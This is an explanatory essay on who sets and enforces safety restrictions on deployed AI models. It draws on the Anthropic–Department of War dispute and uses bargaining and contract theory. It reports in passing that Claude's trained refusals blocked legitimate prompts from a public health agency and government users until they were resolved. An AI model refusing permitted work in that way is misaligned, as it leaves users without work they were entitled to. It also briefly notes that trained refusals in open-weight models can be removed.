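# Who controls safety restrictions on deployed AI models: bargaining power, replaceable suppliers and contracts

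## What a safety restriction is and who can set one

A safety restriction is any limit on what people may do with a deployed AI model, or on what the model will do, wherever the limit comes from. Companies that train AI models (developers) rarely sell them without such limits. The model declines some requests, software around it blocks others, and the organisation buying it (the customer) accepts a list of forbidden uses before getting access. Most customers never run into a restriction that matters to them. When one does, the developer lifts the restriction, the customer gives up the use, or they end the deal.

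In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government and outside partner firms to make the model usable for the agency's mission, and the CDC remained a customer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign in the record that the CDC was unhappy with the outcome (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026).

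The best documented case in which neither side gave way is the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. The Department wanted a contract term allowing "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The government then ordered its agencies to stop using Claude and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a legal finding that excludes a supplier from government systems or contracts on security grounds. The two sides were still in court in November 2026 (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

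### Four layers

A safety restriction can be trained into the model, built into the filters and monitoring around it, or written into a usage policy or a negotiated contract.

Normally, only the developer controls a model's training. A language model learns its behaviour from examples and feedback, which the developer can use to make it refuse whole classes of requests. Anthropic has disabled Claude from tasks such as making biological or nuclear weapons, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and it also trains the model to conform to a "constitution", a set of general principles that the company wrote. A refusal learned this way stays with the model wherever it is used and works without anyone monitoring the customer. But it applies to every buyer of that version, which is why a public health agency had its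 prompts refused. It is also slow to undo. On the evidence before the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic can't update a Claude model like conventional software, so it has to train a new model and replace the old one. Developers can make separate versions for customers with unusual needs, such as Claude Gov, which Anthropic offers to national security users.

Filters and monitoring tools are programs, separate from the model, that check what goes into it and what comes out. TechTarget's *Business vs. provider*, a guide for corporate buyers, lists tools that block unacceptable prompts and harmful outputs, detect unusual activity, and keep logs. The service's operator normally runs these tools and can tighten or loosen them without changing the model.

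Three developers have settled this layer in three different ways with the same customer, the Department of War:

- OpenAI runs the filters itself. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* the company describes a deployment in which its "safety stack" keeps working as it thinks best, and OpenAI claims "full discretion" over that stack.
- Google, by press accounts of a contract it has not published, runs filters that the customer can direct. 9to5Google quotes a commitment to "assist in adjusting its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request".
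- Anthropic supplied Claude Gov with a monitor that scores prompts for risk. The company cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything.

The usage policy is the vendor's list of forbidden uses. The vendor is whoever sells the model to the customer, which may be the developer, a cloud company, or a firm that has built the model into its own product. The vendor writes the policy alone, and the customer accepts it as a condition of access. TechTarget notes that vendors like to keep such lists outside the main contract because they can change a policy unilaterally at any time, whereas a change to the contract needs both signatures. An earlier version of Anthropic's commercial terms, from 2024, made the policy part of the contract and let Anthropic update it, so Anthropic could change the prohibitions after the customer had signed. An archived edition of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*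 lists penalties for a breach that range from throttling access to ending it.

A developer can also loosen a restriction in response to customer feedback. In its *Usage policy update*, Anthropic said it was narrowing a blanket restriction on political uses after users reported that the restriction hindered policy research and civic education.

The developer and the customer write the negotiated contract together, and it can loosen all the restrictions above it. Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* (2026) allows contracts that tailor restrictions to a government customer's mission and legal authorities, if Anthropic judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate. By January 2026, the policy for the Department of War's platforms permitted offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence.

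The vendor sets the terms of that exception. An "any lawful use" clause instead lets the customer use the model for anything the law allows, whatever the vendor's policy. In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the Department to put such language in every contract for AI services. Tillipman (2026), in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, notes that his memo also directed the Department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, reads this as aimed at filters and refusal behaviour as well as written terms. She also asks which provision of OpenAI's agreement controls if the safety stack blocks something that "any lawful use" would permit, which is unclear from the published extracts.

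### How the model reaches the customer

The same four layers can end up in very different hands, depending on the route by which the model travels.

| Route | Who has a say besides the customer | Who can filter, watch or cut off use |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | The developer | The developer |
| Cloud reseller | The developer and the cloud company that hosts the model | The cloud company, and the developer as far as their agreement allows |
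| Integrator's product (an integrator builds another company's model into its own product and sells the whole) | The developer, the integrator, often a cloud company as well | The integrator, and whoever runs the servers underneath |
| Closed government network | The developer until delivery, then the contractors who run the system | The customer and its contractors, unless the developer keeps software or staff inside |
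| Open weights (the developer publishes the model's parameters) | The developer until publication, afterwards only through a licence | Whoever owns the hardware |

Intermediaries make it harder to tell who has promised what to whom. The Department of War has used Claude Gov since March 2025 through the platforms of Anthropic's partners, and according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, those partners agreed to Anthropic's usage policy. Claude also runs on classified networks inside the Maven Smart System, a product of the defence contractor Palantir. Tillipman argues that in such cases the developer's direct agreement with the government may not determine how the military uses the model in the field, because the relevant terms may be in a separate commercial agreement between the integrator and the developer. The developer then has to rely on a third company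 to hold the customer to the rules. In its 2024 terms, Anthropic addressed this by asking the buyer to make "reasonable efforts" to keep its own customers and users within the policy, which is much weaker than a promise from the end user.

Customers can also put pressure on developers through the same chain. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that the Department extended its ban on Anthropic to the work its contractors do for it, and that Lockheed Martin announced it would comply and look to other providers. An integrator may drop a developer because its own customer objects to the developer's restrictions, even if the integrator has no objection to them.

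On a closed network, a developer may be unable to monitor or control its own model. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or a prime contractor. After that, according to undisputed evidence in the California case, the company cannot see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) reports that the government at first argued otherwise but later dropped the claim.

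Classified work can be arranged differently. OpenAI says that its deployment is cloud-only, that it runs the safety stack itself, and that security-cleared OpenAI staff are "in the loop". The company has published only parts of the contract, but if its description is accurate, it has kept some control over classified use that Anthropic did not have.

Developers have the least control over safety restrictions when they release a model's weights. The downloaded model still has its trained refusals, but a user with the right skills can train them out, and a licence that forbids certain uses helps only if the developer learns of the breach and can sue. Open-weight models also give bargaining power to customers who never run them, because a customer can credibly threaten to switch to a model that has no supplier to object to its use, provided the model is good enough for the job.

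### Conditions that customers set

Customers, as well as vendors, impose safety terms. The Department of War's security agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Before any new Claude model goes into operational use, the Department and the cloud providers test it by comparing its responses with baselines and with human answers. Anthropic neither performs nor supervises those tests.

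The contract terms that TechTarget describes for private buyers include a ban on training models with the client's data, human review of outputs in medical or legal work, and liability for harmful results, which each side tries to shift to the other. A buyer may also want the right to audit the vendor, a named oversight function at the vendor, and notice before the vendor changes the model. Notice matters more than with most software because a new model version can add or remove refusals, and the customer's tests of the old version no longer establish how the new one will behave.

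"Any lawful use" is also a condition set by a customer, and the US government has tried to extend it beyond the military. Tillipman reports that the General Services Administration, which handles procurement for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would bar AI systems from refusing requests on the basis of a contractor's "discretionary policies". A vendor that trained its model to refuse certain requests might have to supply a different model if it agreed to the clause.

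### Right, means and leverage

People arguing about who controls a model tend to treat three separate questions as one: who has the legal right to set or lift a restriction, who has the technical means to enforce that decision, and who has the bargaining power to insist on it when the other side refuses.

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that its two exceptions concerned "high-level usage areas, and not operational decision-making". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the usage policy for the Department "a purely contractual limit", which the company could not enforce technologically or directly monitor. If the Department had breached either exception, Anthropic could have objected only after finding out about it.

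The government's worry had some basis, though, because a model trained to refuse certain requests can restrict its users even when the company has no access to it. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit gave weight to past cases in which built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Its majority concluded that training alone could constrain the Department's operations, even if Anthropic could not access the model after deployment, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer adds that Anthropic had later resolved those refusals. Anthropic therefore had some technical means of restricting use, but they did not match its right to do so, because neither court's account shows that training would have stopped the two uses its policy forbade.

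Google can adjust Gemini's filters, but it has reportedly promised to do so when the government asks, and it has no right to veto lawful operational decisions. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly complained that the company was relying on "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026).

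Neither rights nor means explain why one developer got terms that another did not. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, came close to explaining this in remarks to his staff, quoted by Tillipman. He hoped that having the best models would keep the government willing to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them", and he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted. His remarks are about leverage, which three concepts help to analyze.

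A party's outside option is what it gets if it walks away from the deal. When Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Department "had many other vendors to choose from", he was describing the Department's outside option. Anthropic also had one, its business with other customers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help move the Department off Claude.

Substitutability is how closely another available model can match the current one on a customer's job, and switching cost is what the customer must spend or lose to switch. Both depend on the customer and the job as much as on the model. Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" from dropping Claude because it did not depend on a single vendor for any part of its work. But the military had Claude embedded in many of its platforms and gave itself six months to phase it out. According to a Washington Post report that Tillipman cites, commanders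 relied on Claude so heavily that the administration would have used "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready.

The parties' own statements about this deserve some suspicion because they make them while bargaining. At the same February meeting, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and threatened either to exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Exclusion is a sensible threat if Claude is easy to replace, while compulsion is sensible if Claude is hard to replace. An ordinary company could only have threatened to take its business elsewhere.

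Customers can also line up alternative suppliers before they need them. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, called avoiding dependence on a single vendor a priority when Google joined OpenAI and xAI in granting broad classified access, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Contracts with several vendors give the Pentagon alternatives, but how much they help in a dispute with one vendor depends on whether the other vendors' models can do the same work.

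## Bargaining models: how the cost of replacing a supplier decides the terms

Economists use bargaining models to work out how much an alternative supplier is worth to a customer in a negotiation. In these models, if the customer and the developer can freely adjust the price, a good substitute lowers the price of the AI model and leaves the safety restriction in place. Substitutes put restrictions at risk when the parties can't settle a disagreement over them with money, which is often the case for several reasons.

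### Splitting the gains

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, considered two people who can both gain from a deal but could agree on different terms. He assumed that both are rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about each other's preferences. He then set conditions for a reasonable agreement. No other agreement should be better for both. If their positions are symmetrical, they should gain equally. And removing deals they would not have chosen should not change their choice. Nash proved that only one solution meets these conditions: the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains, each measured against what that party would have without a deal.

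When the parties can pay each other, they choose the terms that create the most total value, then set the payment so that both gain the same amount.

Suppose that a model is worth 100 to a customer without a certain restriction and 90 with it. Dropping the restriction would cost the developer 15, which could stand for damage to its reputation, legal exposure, staff who resign, or simply how strongly it objects to the use. Supplying the model costs nothing extra. Restricted use then creates 90 in total, while unrestricted use creates 85 (100 minus 15), so the parties keep the restriction and bargain over the price. Setting their gains equal gives:

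price = (90 − customer's outside option + developer's outside option) / 2

If neither party has any alternative, the price is 45. If the customer could instead buy a rival model that is worth 88 to it and sells for 40, with a switching cost of 5, switching would leave it with 43. Having this alternative lowers the price it pays its current supplier by 21.5, to 23.5, but the restriction stays in place.

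A customer in this position could demand unrestricted use, but it would do better to accept the restriction in return for a discount. Suppose the two sides start with a deal for unrestricted use, then restore the restriction and cut the price by 12.5. The customer loses 10 in usefulness and saves 12.5, while the developer loses 12.5 in revenue and avoids a loss of 15 from unrestricted use. Both are better off by 2.5, whatever the original price was. If the restriction instead reduced usefulness by 20, the customer would pay the developer to lift it, even if the developer were the only supplier in the world.

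*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) makes the same argument about legal rights. In its example, a rancher's third steer destroys $3 of a neighbouring farmer's crops each year. If the rancher is liable, he pays the farmer $3 for keeping that steer. If he isn't liable, the farmer would pay him up to $3 to get rid of it, so the rancher gives up $3 by keeping it. The steer costs him $3 in both cases, so the law changes who pays whom but not the size of his herd.

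The same goes for the right to restrict a model. If the developer holds that right, the restriction stays, because the customer would offer at most 10 to have it lifted and the developer would want at least 15. If the customer has a contractual right to unrestricted use, the restriction still survives, because the developer can buy it back for something between 10 and 15.

Medema (2020) states the conditions under which the Coase theorem holds as a matter of logic. If agents are rational and bargaining costs nothing, they will reach an efficient outcome however the law first distributes the rights. They will reach the same outcome under every initial distribution only if an extra unit of money also matters equally to everyone and nobody's wealth limits what they can offer for the things they value.

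In this example, a better substitute only lowers the price as long as the customer's outside option is worth 90 or less. If it is worth more, the customer leaves. It won't accept the restricted model even for free, and the developer would have to charge at least 15 for unrestricted use to cover its cost, which would leave the customer with 85 at most.

### When a threat to leave counts

The fall in price from 45 to 23.5 depends on treating the customer's outside option as its starting point in the negotiation, which is debatable. At a price of 45, the customer gets 45 from the deal (90 minus 45) but would get only 43 by leaving, so the developer could reasonably ignore a threat to leave.

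Under the outside-option principle, a threat to leave matters only if leaving beats the deal that the parties would otherwise reach. The principle comes from a type of bargaining model that Stahl first investigated in 1967 and that Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, developed for talks with no deadline. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and each can accept the other's proposal or reject it and make a new one. Delay leaves both worse off. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, explain that under fairly general assumptions about impatience, this game has a single equilibrium in which no player relies on an empty threat, and the players agree at once. If they are equally patient and can reply quickly, they split the pie about equally.

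Adding a right to walk out changes nothing in that game unless a player's outside option exceeds what the player would get by staying. When it does, the player receives the value of the outside option and the other player keeps the rest. The two methods therefore give different prices for the restricted model:

| Customer's alternative | Value of leaving | Price if the outside option is the starting point | Price under the outside-option principle |
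|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| Rival worth 88, priced at 40, switching cost 5 | 43 | 23.5 | 45 |
| Rival worth 95, priced at 40, no switching cost | 55 | 17.5 | 35 |

Under the second method, a substitute affects the terms only if switching to it would be better for the customer than the deal they would otherwise get from their current supplier. The supplier then has to improve its offer just enough to keep the customer from leaving.

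The right method depends on why the parties want to settle. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) compares a game in which the players dislike delay with one in which they fear the talks will break down. Both games lead to Nash's solution as these pressures become small, but from different starting points. The starting point is what each party gets during the talks if delay pushes them to agree, and what each would get after a breakdown if that is what they fear. So an alternative worth 43 can bring the price down to 23.5 if some outside event might end the talks, but it doesn't change the price if the talks end only when the customer chooses to leave.

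For a customer that already uses the model, whether it keeps access during the talks may matter more than any rival supplier. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein give the example of a strike, where wage bargaining starts from what the employer and the workers receive while the strike lasts. A customer that can keep using the model under the old terms loses little by waiting. If the developer can suspend access during the talks, the customer is under more pressure than the developer to settle quickly.

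Patience alone can greatly increase a party's share. In the alternating-offers game, if delay reduces the deal's value twice as fast for the customer as for the developer, the developer gets two-thirds of the 90 and the price rises from 45 to 60. The effect is more extreme when each round costs the players a fixed sum. Rubinstein showed that the player who makes the first offer then takes everything if their cost is lower than the other player's.

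These results depend on the rules of the game. In the version behind the table, players can leave only after rejecting an offer themselves, so the other side always has a last chance to keep them. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein report that if players can instead leave when the other side rejects their offer, as in a quick telephone deal, there are several equilibria, and a final offer works as a threat in only some of them. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* discusses a game in which only one player has an outside option. A small option again has no effect, but one large enough to matter generally leads to several possible outcomes, all better for that player than leaving.

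*An outside option experiment* (Binmore, Shaked and Sutton, 1989) tested the principle in the laboratory by comparing two methods of predicting how people bargain. The conventional method takes outside options as the starting point, while the strategic method treats them as irrelevant unless a bargainer would really go elsewhere. The strategic prediction performed well by comparison.

Later evidence is less favourable to the theory. *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options* (Kahn and Murnighan, 1993) varied, in combination, the cost of delay, whether players had outside options, the chance that the game would end early, and who moved first. The results largely refuted the game-theoretic predictions, and the bargainers often failed to reach an efficient outcome. Players without an outside option demanded more than the theory predicted, and those with one seemed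 to expect this. Still, when the theory predicted a larger difference between two situations, behaviour tended to differ more as well. This gives some reason to trust the direction of the effects in the table, but little reason to trust the exact prices. Neither experiment studied purchases of AI models, which are negotiated by organisations with lawyers, budgets and a public to answer to.

### Why the parties may not settle it with money

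Under either method, the restriction in the example stays and only the price changes. Coase himself called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". Parties have to find each other, negotiate, draw up a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. Checking is a particular problem here, because a developer that gives a discount in return for a restriction wants to know that the customer is following it, and Anthropic cannot see how a customer uses Claude on a closed government network.

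A developer may be unwilling to allow a use at any price, which means its cost of allowing that use is larger than anything the customer could offer, rather than 15. Any contract the two sign will then include the restriction, but they may fail to agree on one. If the restriction cuts the model's value to the customer from 100 to 40, and the customer can get 43 elsewhere, no price is acceptable to both.

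Customers can have red lines too. The Department of War objected to a private company's having any say over lawful military operations, and a discount doesn't address that kind of objection. When both sides commit themselves in public, they may be unable to reach a deal that would have suited both. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a model by Crawford (1982) in which the players make demands before they know how much they would lose by backing down. Some negotiations in the model end in impasse, and increasing that loss doesn't necessarily make impasse less common.

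Fear of precedent makes a developer less willing to lift a restriction. Suppose a customer loses 20 from the restriction and offers the developer 17.5 to lift it. If the developer would lose 15 by lifting it for that customer alone, it gains by accepting. But if it expects two more customers to insist on the same exception without paying, its loss rises to 45 and it refuses. Buyers face the same problem when a vendor asks for an exception. Hegseth wanted "any lawful use" language in every AI contract, so an exception for Anthropic would have given other vendors a reason to ask for one.

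Private information can also make a deal fail. Only the customer knows whether it loses 10 or 20 from the restriction, and only the developer knows whether it would lose 15 or 50 by lifting it. Each has a reason to exaggerate, so they may not believe each other. Claims about outside options raise the same problem. *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information* (2022) considers a player who claims that its alternative has improved. If the other party can't check the claim, it has little reason to respond. A customer can get around this by letting the developer see it test a rival's model or sign a second contract.

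The most serious difficulty is harm to people who take no part in the negotiation. Suppose again that the restriction costs the customer 20 and that lifting it costs the developer 15. They agree to lift it and gain 5 between them. If the newly permitted use does 30 of harm to other people, the net loss is 25. Those people could in principle pay to keep the restriction, but people under surveillance, for example, may not know that a negotiation is going on, let alone be able to organise and make an offer.

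Coase discussed a similar case, factory smoke that affects a vast number of people, and named direct government regulation as an alternative to private bargaining. Regulation is harder to get when the customer is part of the government, because another part, such as a legislature or a court, would have to impose a limit that the department buying the model doesn't want.

### The customer's choice at a fixed price

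Many customers never negotiate a price. They buy access at a published rate, which is the same whether or not they mind a restriction. An example from Nash's paper helps explain why this matters. Two people, Bill and Jack, trade small possessions without money. In the solution, Bill gives Jack a ball that is worth 2 to Bill and only 1 to Jack. This is wasteful, but Bill gets a pen, a toy and a knife that he values highly, and he has no better way to compensate Jack. With money, he could keep the ball and pay Jack in cash.

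A developer that can't cut its price to keep a customer may drop a safety restriction instead, even if the restriction matters more to the developer than to the customer.

Whether the customer can force that choice depends on how good its alternatives are. Assume that all vendors charge the same price and that the best rival has no restriction. Staying gives the customer the value of the current model minus the loss from the restriction. Leaving gives it the value of the rival minus the switching cost. The price is the same on both sides and drops out, so the customer accepts the restriction if:

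loss from the restriction ≤ quality gap + switching cost

The quality gap is how much more the current model would be worth to this customer than the rival if neither had restrictions. In the running example, the loss is 10. If the rival is worth 88, the gap is 12, and a switching cost of 5 brings the right-hand side to 17, so the customer stays despite the loss. If the rival is worth 95 and there is no switching cost, the right-hand side is 5, and the customer leaves.

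The comparison can also include a difference in price. If the rival worth 88 is also 8 cheaper, the right-hand side falls from 17 to 9 and the customer leaves. A developer that can make exceptions to its price list can also use price to keep customers. Against the rival worth 95, a discount of 5 would be enough to keep both the customer and the restriction, whereas dropping the restriction would cost 15. A developer that wants to protect its restrictions therefore has good reason to negotiate prices with the customers who object to them.

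The customer pays the switching cost once, but the loss from the restriction recurs. Suppose switching would cost the customer 15 and benefit it by 5 a year. It would take three years to recover the cost, so a customer that expects to replace its AI model sooner than that will stay. Part of the cost is testing and rewriting software around the new model, and a customer that has built its systems to work with several models has already done some of that work. Switching costs also expose a customer to worse terms after it has committed to a supplier, which economists call hold-up.

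All of these quantities differ between customers, so whether a customer accepts a restriction does too. A bank that never wants to do what the policy forbids loses nothing from the restriction and will accept it regardless of what rivals exist. An intelligence agency may lose a great deal from the same restriction, but if only one model has approval to run on its network, the agency can't yet switch to an equally capable rival.

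### The developer's choice, and what a penalty adds

Suppose that the customer really would leave. The developer must then compare the cost of yielding with what it loses by refusing. It yields if:

cost of yielding < profit at stake + penalty

The penalty is any harm the customer can do to the developer beyond taking its own business elsewhere. If yielding would cost the developer 50 and the customer brings in a profit of 40, the developer refuses. If there is also a penalty of 30, refusing would cost 70 in lost profit and penalty combined, so the developer yields.

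The developer risks losing its profit from a customer only if the customer would be better off leaving. If a customer has no good substitute and the developer knows it, the developer will expect it to stay, so the customer has to threaten a penalty instead. Most private customers can threaten little, perhaps some bad publicity or the cancellation of other contracts with the same company. A government can threaten more because, as Coase observed, it can "avoid the market altogether, which a firm can never do", by conscripting or seizing property. Hegseth threatened penalties of this kind when he said he would exclude Anthropic as a supply chain risk or compel it to supply Claude.

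A threatened penalty works only if the developer thinks it is likely enough to take effect. In the example, refusing costs the developer 40 in profit, and the penalty has to add at least 10 to that expected cost before the developer gives way. A penalty of 30 is enough only if the developer thinks it has more than a one-in-three chance of taking effect. A company that expects a court to block the penalty may therefore refuse, even if it would have given way to a certain penalty of the same size.

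The customer also has to be willing to carry out the threat. Punishing a developer that has already refused may gain the customer nothing from that developer, although it could make other vendors more careful. In a later model of Nash's, which Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein summarise, each party first commits to what it will do if the talks fail, and then they bargain with those commitments in place. The commitments have to be binding, or the other side will ignore them.

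A threat is weaker if carrying it out would also hurt the party making it. In the version with flexible prices and no outside options, the price was 45. If the customer makes a binding threat to impose 30 of harm on the developer, the price falls to 30. If the customer would also lose 30 by carrying out the threat, the price returns to 45. Excluding a supplier is therefore a weaker threat when the customer depends on that supplier's model.

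A penalty therefore gets the customer a lower price for the model when prices are flexible, but at a fixed price it can only change the other terms, and the restriction is one of the few that can still be changed.

### One rival without the restriction

The rival model's vendor also decides what to restrict, although the analysis so far has treated those restrictions as fixed. Each vendor's decision affects what the others can refuse without losing business.

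In this example, two equally good vendors charge the same price, and their customers all dislike a certain restriction. Customers can switch vendors for free, and they bring in a total profit of 80. If both vendors have the same policy, they split the customers equally. If only one drops the restriction, it gets all of them. Dropping the restriction costs a vendor 15. Each cell gives vendor A's result first.

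| | B keeps the restriction | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the restriction** | 40, 40 | 0, 65 |
| **A drops it** | 65, 0 | 25, 25 |

A does better by dropping the restriction whether B keeps it (65 against 40) or drops it (25 against 0), and the same is true for B. So both drop it and get 25 each, when they could have had 40 each by keeping it. This happens even if neither is reckless, because each dislikes the use enough to give up 15 to prevent it but would lose 40 by refusing.

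Stronger convictions help a vendor keep its restriction, but they don't necessarily prevent the restricted use. If dropping the restriction would mean a loss of 50 for A, A keeps it whatever B does. But suppose B doesn't mind the use at all. B drops the restriction, the customers move to B and do what A would have forbidden, and A loses its influence over them. Adding eight more vendors with A's convictions would make no difference, because the customers need only one vendor that allows the use. This is why Altman's expectation that at least one competitor would offer the government whatever it wanted matters so much for the bargaining position of the other vendors.

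A customer can credibly threaten to switch only if the rival is good enough. If the vendor's model has a quality of 100, the rival's has a quality of 88, and the switching cost is 5, the vendor can impose restrictions that reduce its model's value to the customer by up to 17, even if the rival has none. If the rival improves to 95, that limit falls to 10. Customers can therefore leave over restrictions they accepted when the vendor was far ahead, even if the restrictions have not changed. A rival also needs enough computing capacity and, for government work, the right security approvals. An open-weight model that is close enough in quality weakens every vendor's bargaining position.

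A law that forbids the use to every customer removes the problem, because switching to a rival no longer makes the use legally available. In the example, the restriction now lowers the value of the rival's model from 95 to 85, while the original model is still worth 90. The customer therefore stays, and the vendor doesn't lose business by refusing. An "any lawful use" clause also doesn't permit a use that the law bans. The ban only works if it applies to the customer or to every supplier the customer could turn to, including foreign companies and those that publish open-weight models.

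Vendors could also agree to keep the restriction. Both would get 40 instead of 25, but each would still gain by breaking the agreement, so they would need a way to detect and punish violations. The agreement might also be illegal, because US antitrust law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A joint promise not to sell a certain use of a product, or not to deal with a customer who insists on it, could look like a boycott. The vendors could argue that their purpose was safety, but that defense might fail. Each company would take much less legal risk by deciding on its restrictions independently and publishing them. Others may then follow, but they would have no obligation to.

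A large buyer such as the Department of War can act alone to demand the same clause from every vendor, but the vendors would have to coordinate to refuse it together.

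## Contract theory: who decides what the contract leaves open

In the bargaining models, both sides know which restriction they are arguing about. But when a customer signs a contract for an AI model, neither side knows every use that will come up while the contract runs. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't settle what happens in every situation. The right to decide what the contract leaves open is called the residual control right. For a general-purpose model, this right can matter more than the list of forbidden uses.

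Hart (2017) observes in his Nobel lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, that real contracts are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". An AI contract has more cases to cover than most. If it distinguished only 30 tasks, 20 kinds of data and 5 degrees of human supervision, it would have 3,000 combinations to cover. The customer's purpose would add more, since the same summary of a thousand messages could help a fraud inquiry or a campaign against political opponents. New versions of the model can also do things that nobody thought to forbid. A broad phrase such as "mass surveillance" covers many cases at once, but someone still has to decide whether a new use falls under it.

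The way a contract is drafted affects who holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide what the contract leaves open. If the contract lists permitted uses, the customer needs the developer's consent for anything else, but if it lists forbidden uses, the customer can go ahead with the rest. An "any lawful use" clause therefore gives the residual control right to the customer, within the law, while a usage policy that the developer can amend gives it to the developer.

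Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights, which belong to the owner of the asset. In their example, a publisher orders a certain number of copies of a book from a printer, and the contract doesn't mention a second print run. Whoever owns the printing press decides whether there will be one. An AI service uses several assets with different owners. The developer owns the model, a cloud company may own the servers, and the customer owns its data.

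### Hold-up

The right to decide what a contract leaves open is most valuable when the other side has already spent money it can't recover, because whoever has the right can then extract better terms, a problem known as hold-up.

*Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978) gives the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher that has agreed to pay $5,500 a day. The press costs $1,500 a day to run, and its purchase price, spread over time, adds $4,000 a day, so the owner just breaks even. The only other publisher who could use the press where it stands would pay at most $3,500. Once the press is installed, the first publisher can therefore push the rent down to just over $3,500, because the owner would still earn more by accepting than by switching.

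The press owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper loses a lot if it can't print for even a short time, so the owner can demand more money by threatening to remove the press. Klein and colleagues point out that this threat is credible even if removing the press would be illegal, because the publisher would suffer the damage before a court could order a remedy. A customer that depends on an AI model every day has the same problem if the model's developer can suspend access.

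Suppose a customer spends 20 to build a model into its work, and that spending would be useless with any other model. The result is worth 50. If the developer can revoke access and uses this power to take half, the customer gets 25 and nets 5, so it invests. If the result is worth only 36, the customer gets 18 and loses 2. It foresees this and doesn't invest, so the two sides forgo a joint gain of 16.

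Instead of taking its half in money, the developer could add a restriction that makes the result worth 18 less. The customer would still keep using the model, because it has lost the 20 whether it stays or leaves. A developer might do this in good faith, for example after discovering a new danger, but the customer would lose just as much. So even an honest developer can scare off customers if it keeps an unlimited right to change its restrictions.

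Developers can be the victims too. Suppose a developer could spend 20 on testing and safeguards for one customer's deployment. The safeguards would save the developer 36 in legal trouble and damage to its reputation, but the customer would lose 6 in convenience, leaving a joint gain of 10 after the spending. If the customer has the right to override the safeguards, the developer has to pay it not to, perhaps through a discount. Overriding them is worth 6 to the customer and preventing this is worth 36 to the developer, so if they split the difference of 30 equally, the discount is 21. The developer would then keep only 15 of the 36, which is less than the 20 it would have to spend, so it doesn't build the safeguards.

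### Which side should have the right

A company can avoid hold-up by buying its supplier. But Grossman and Hart argue that this only moves the problem, because the supplier's manager loses control and now has less reason to invest. In their model, two firms first sign a contract that allocates control rights. Each manager then makes an investment that no court could verify. Once it becomes clear which decisions the contract left open, the firms renegotiate at no cost and split the gain equally. They always end up making the best decision available at that point, so the only thing that can go wrong is the earlier investment. In the simplest case:

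reward for investing = ½ × what the investment adds if talks fail + ½ × what it adds if they succeed

For the customer whose project is worth 50, these two amounts are 0 and 50 if the developer can revoke access, so its reward is 25. If the developer can't, both amounts are 50 and the customer gets the full value of its work.

Giving one firm all the control makes it invest more, sometimes too much, while the other invests too little. Control should therefore go to the firm whose investment matters more. If a decision hardly affects one firm, the other should make it.

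This example combines the two earlier ones. The customer's project is worth 36, and the developer's safeguards are worth 36 to the developer. The customer already uses the model on a small scale, so each investment is worth making without the other, and the parties agree on a price for access in advance.

| Who decides the open questions | Customer builds its project (joint gain 16) | Developer builds its safeguards (joint gain 10) | Total |
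|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | No | Yes | 10 |
| Customer | Yes | No | 16 |
| Customer has guaranteed access, developer controls safeguards | Yes | Yes | 26 |

If one side must have all the control, it should be the customer. It should be the developer instead if the safeguards were worth 44 to the developer, because their joint gain would then be 18. Dividing the rights is better than giving them all to either side, because each side then controls what its own investment depends on. However, a developer with complete control over safeguards could tighten them until the model was useless, which amounts to revoking access. The contract would have to limit how far the safeguards can interfere with the customer's work, and that limit is hard to write down.

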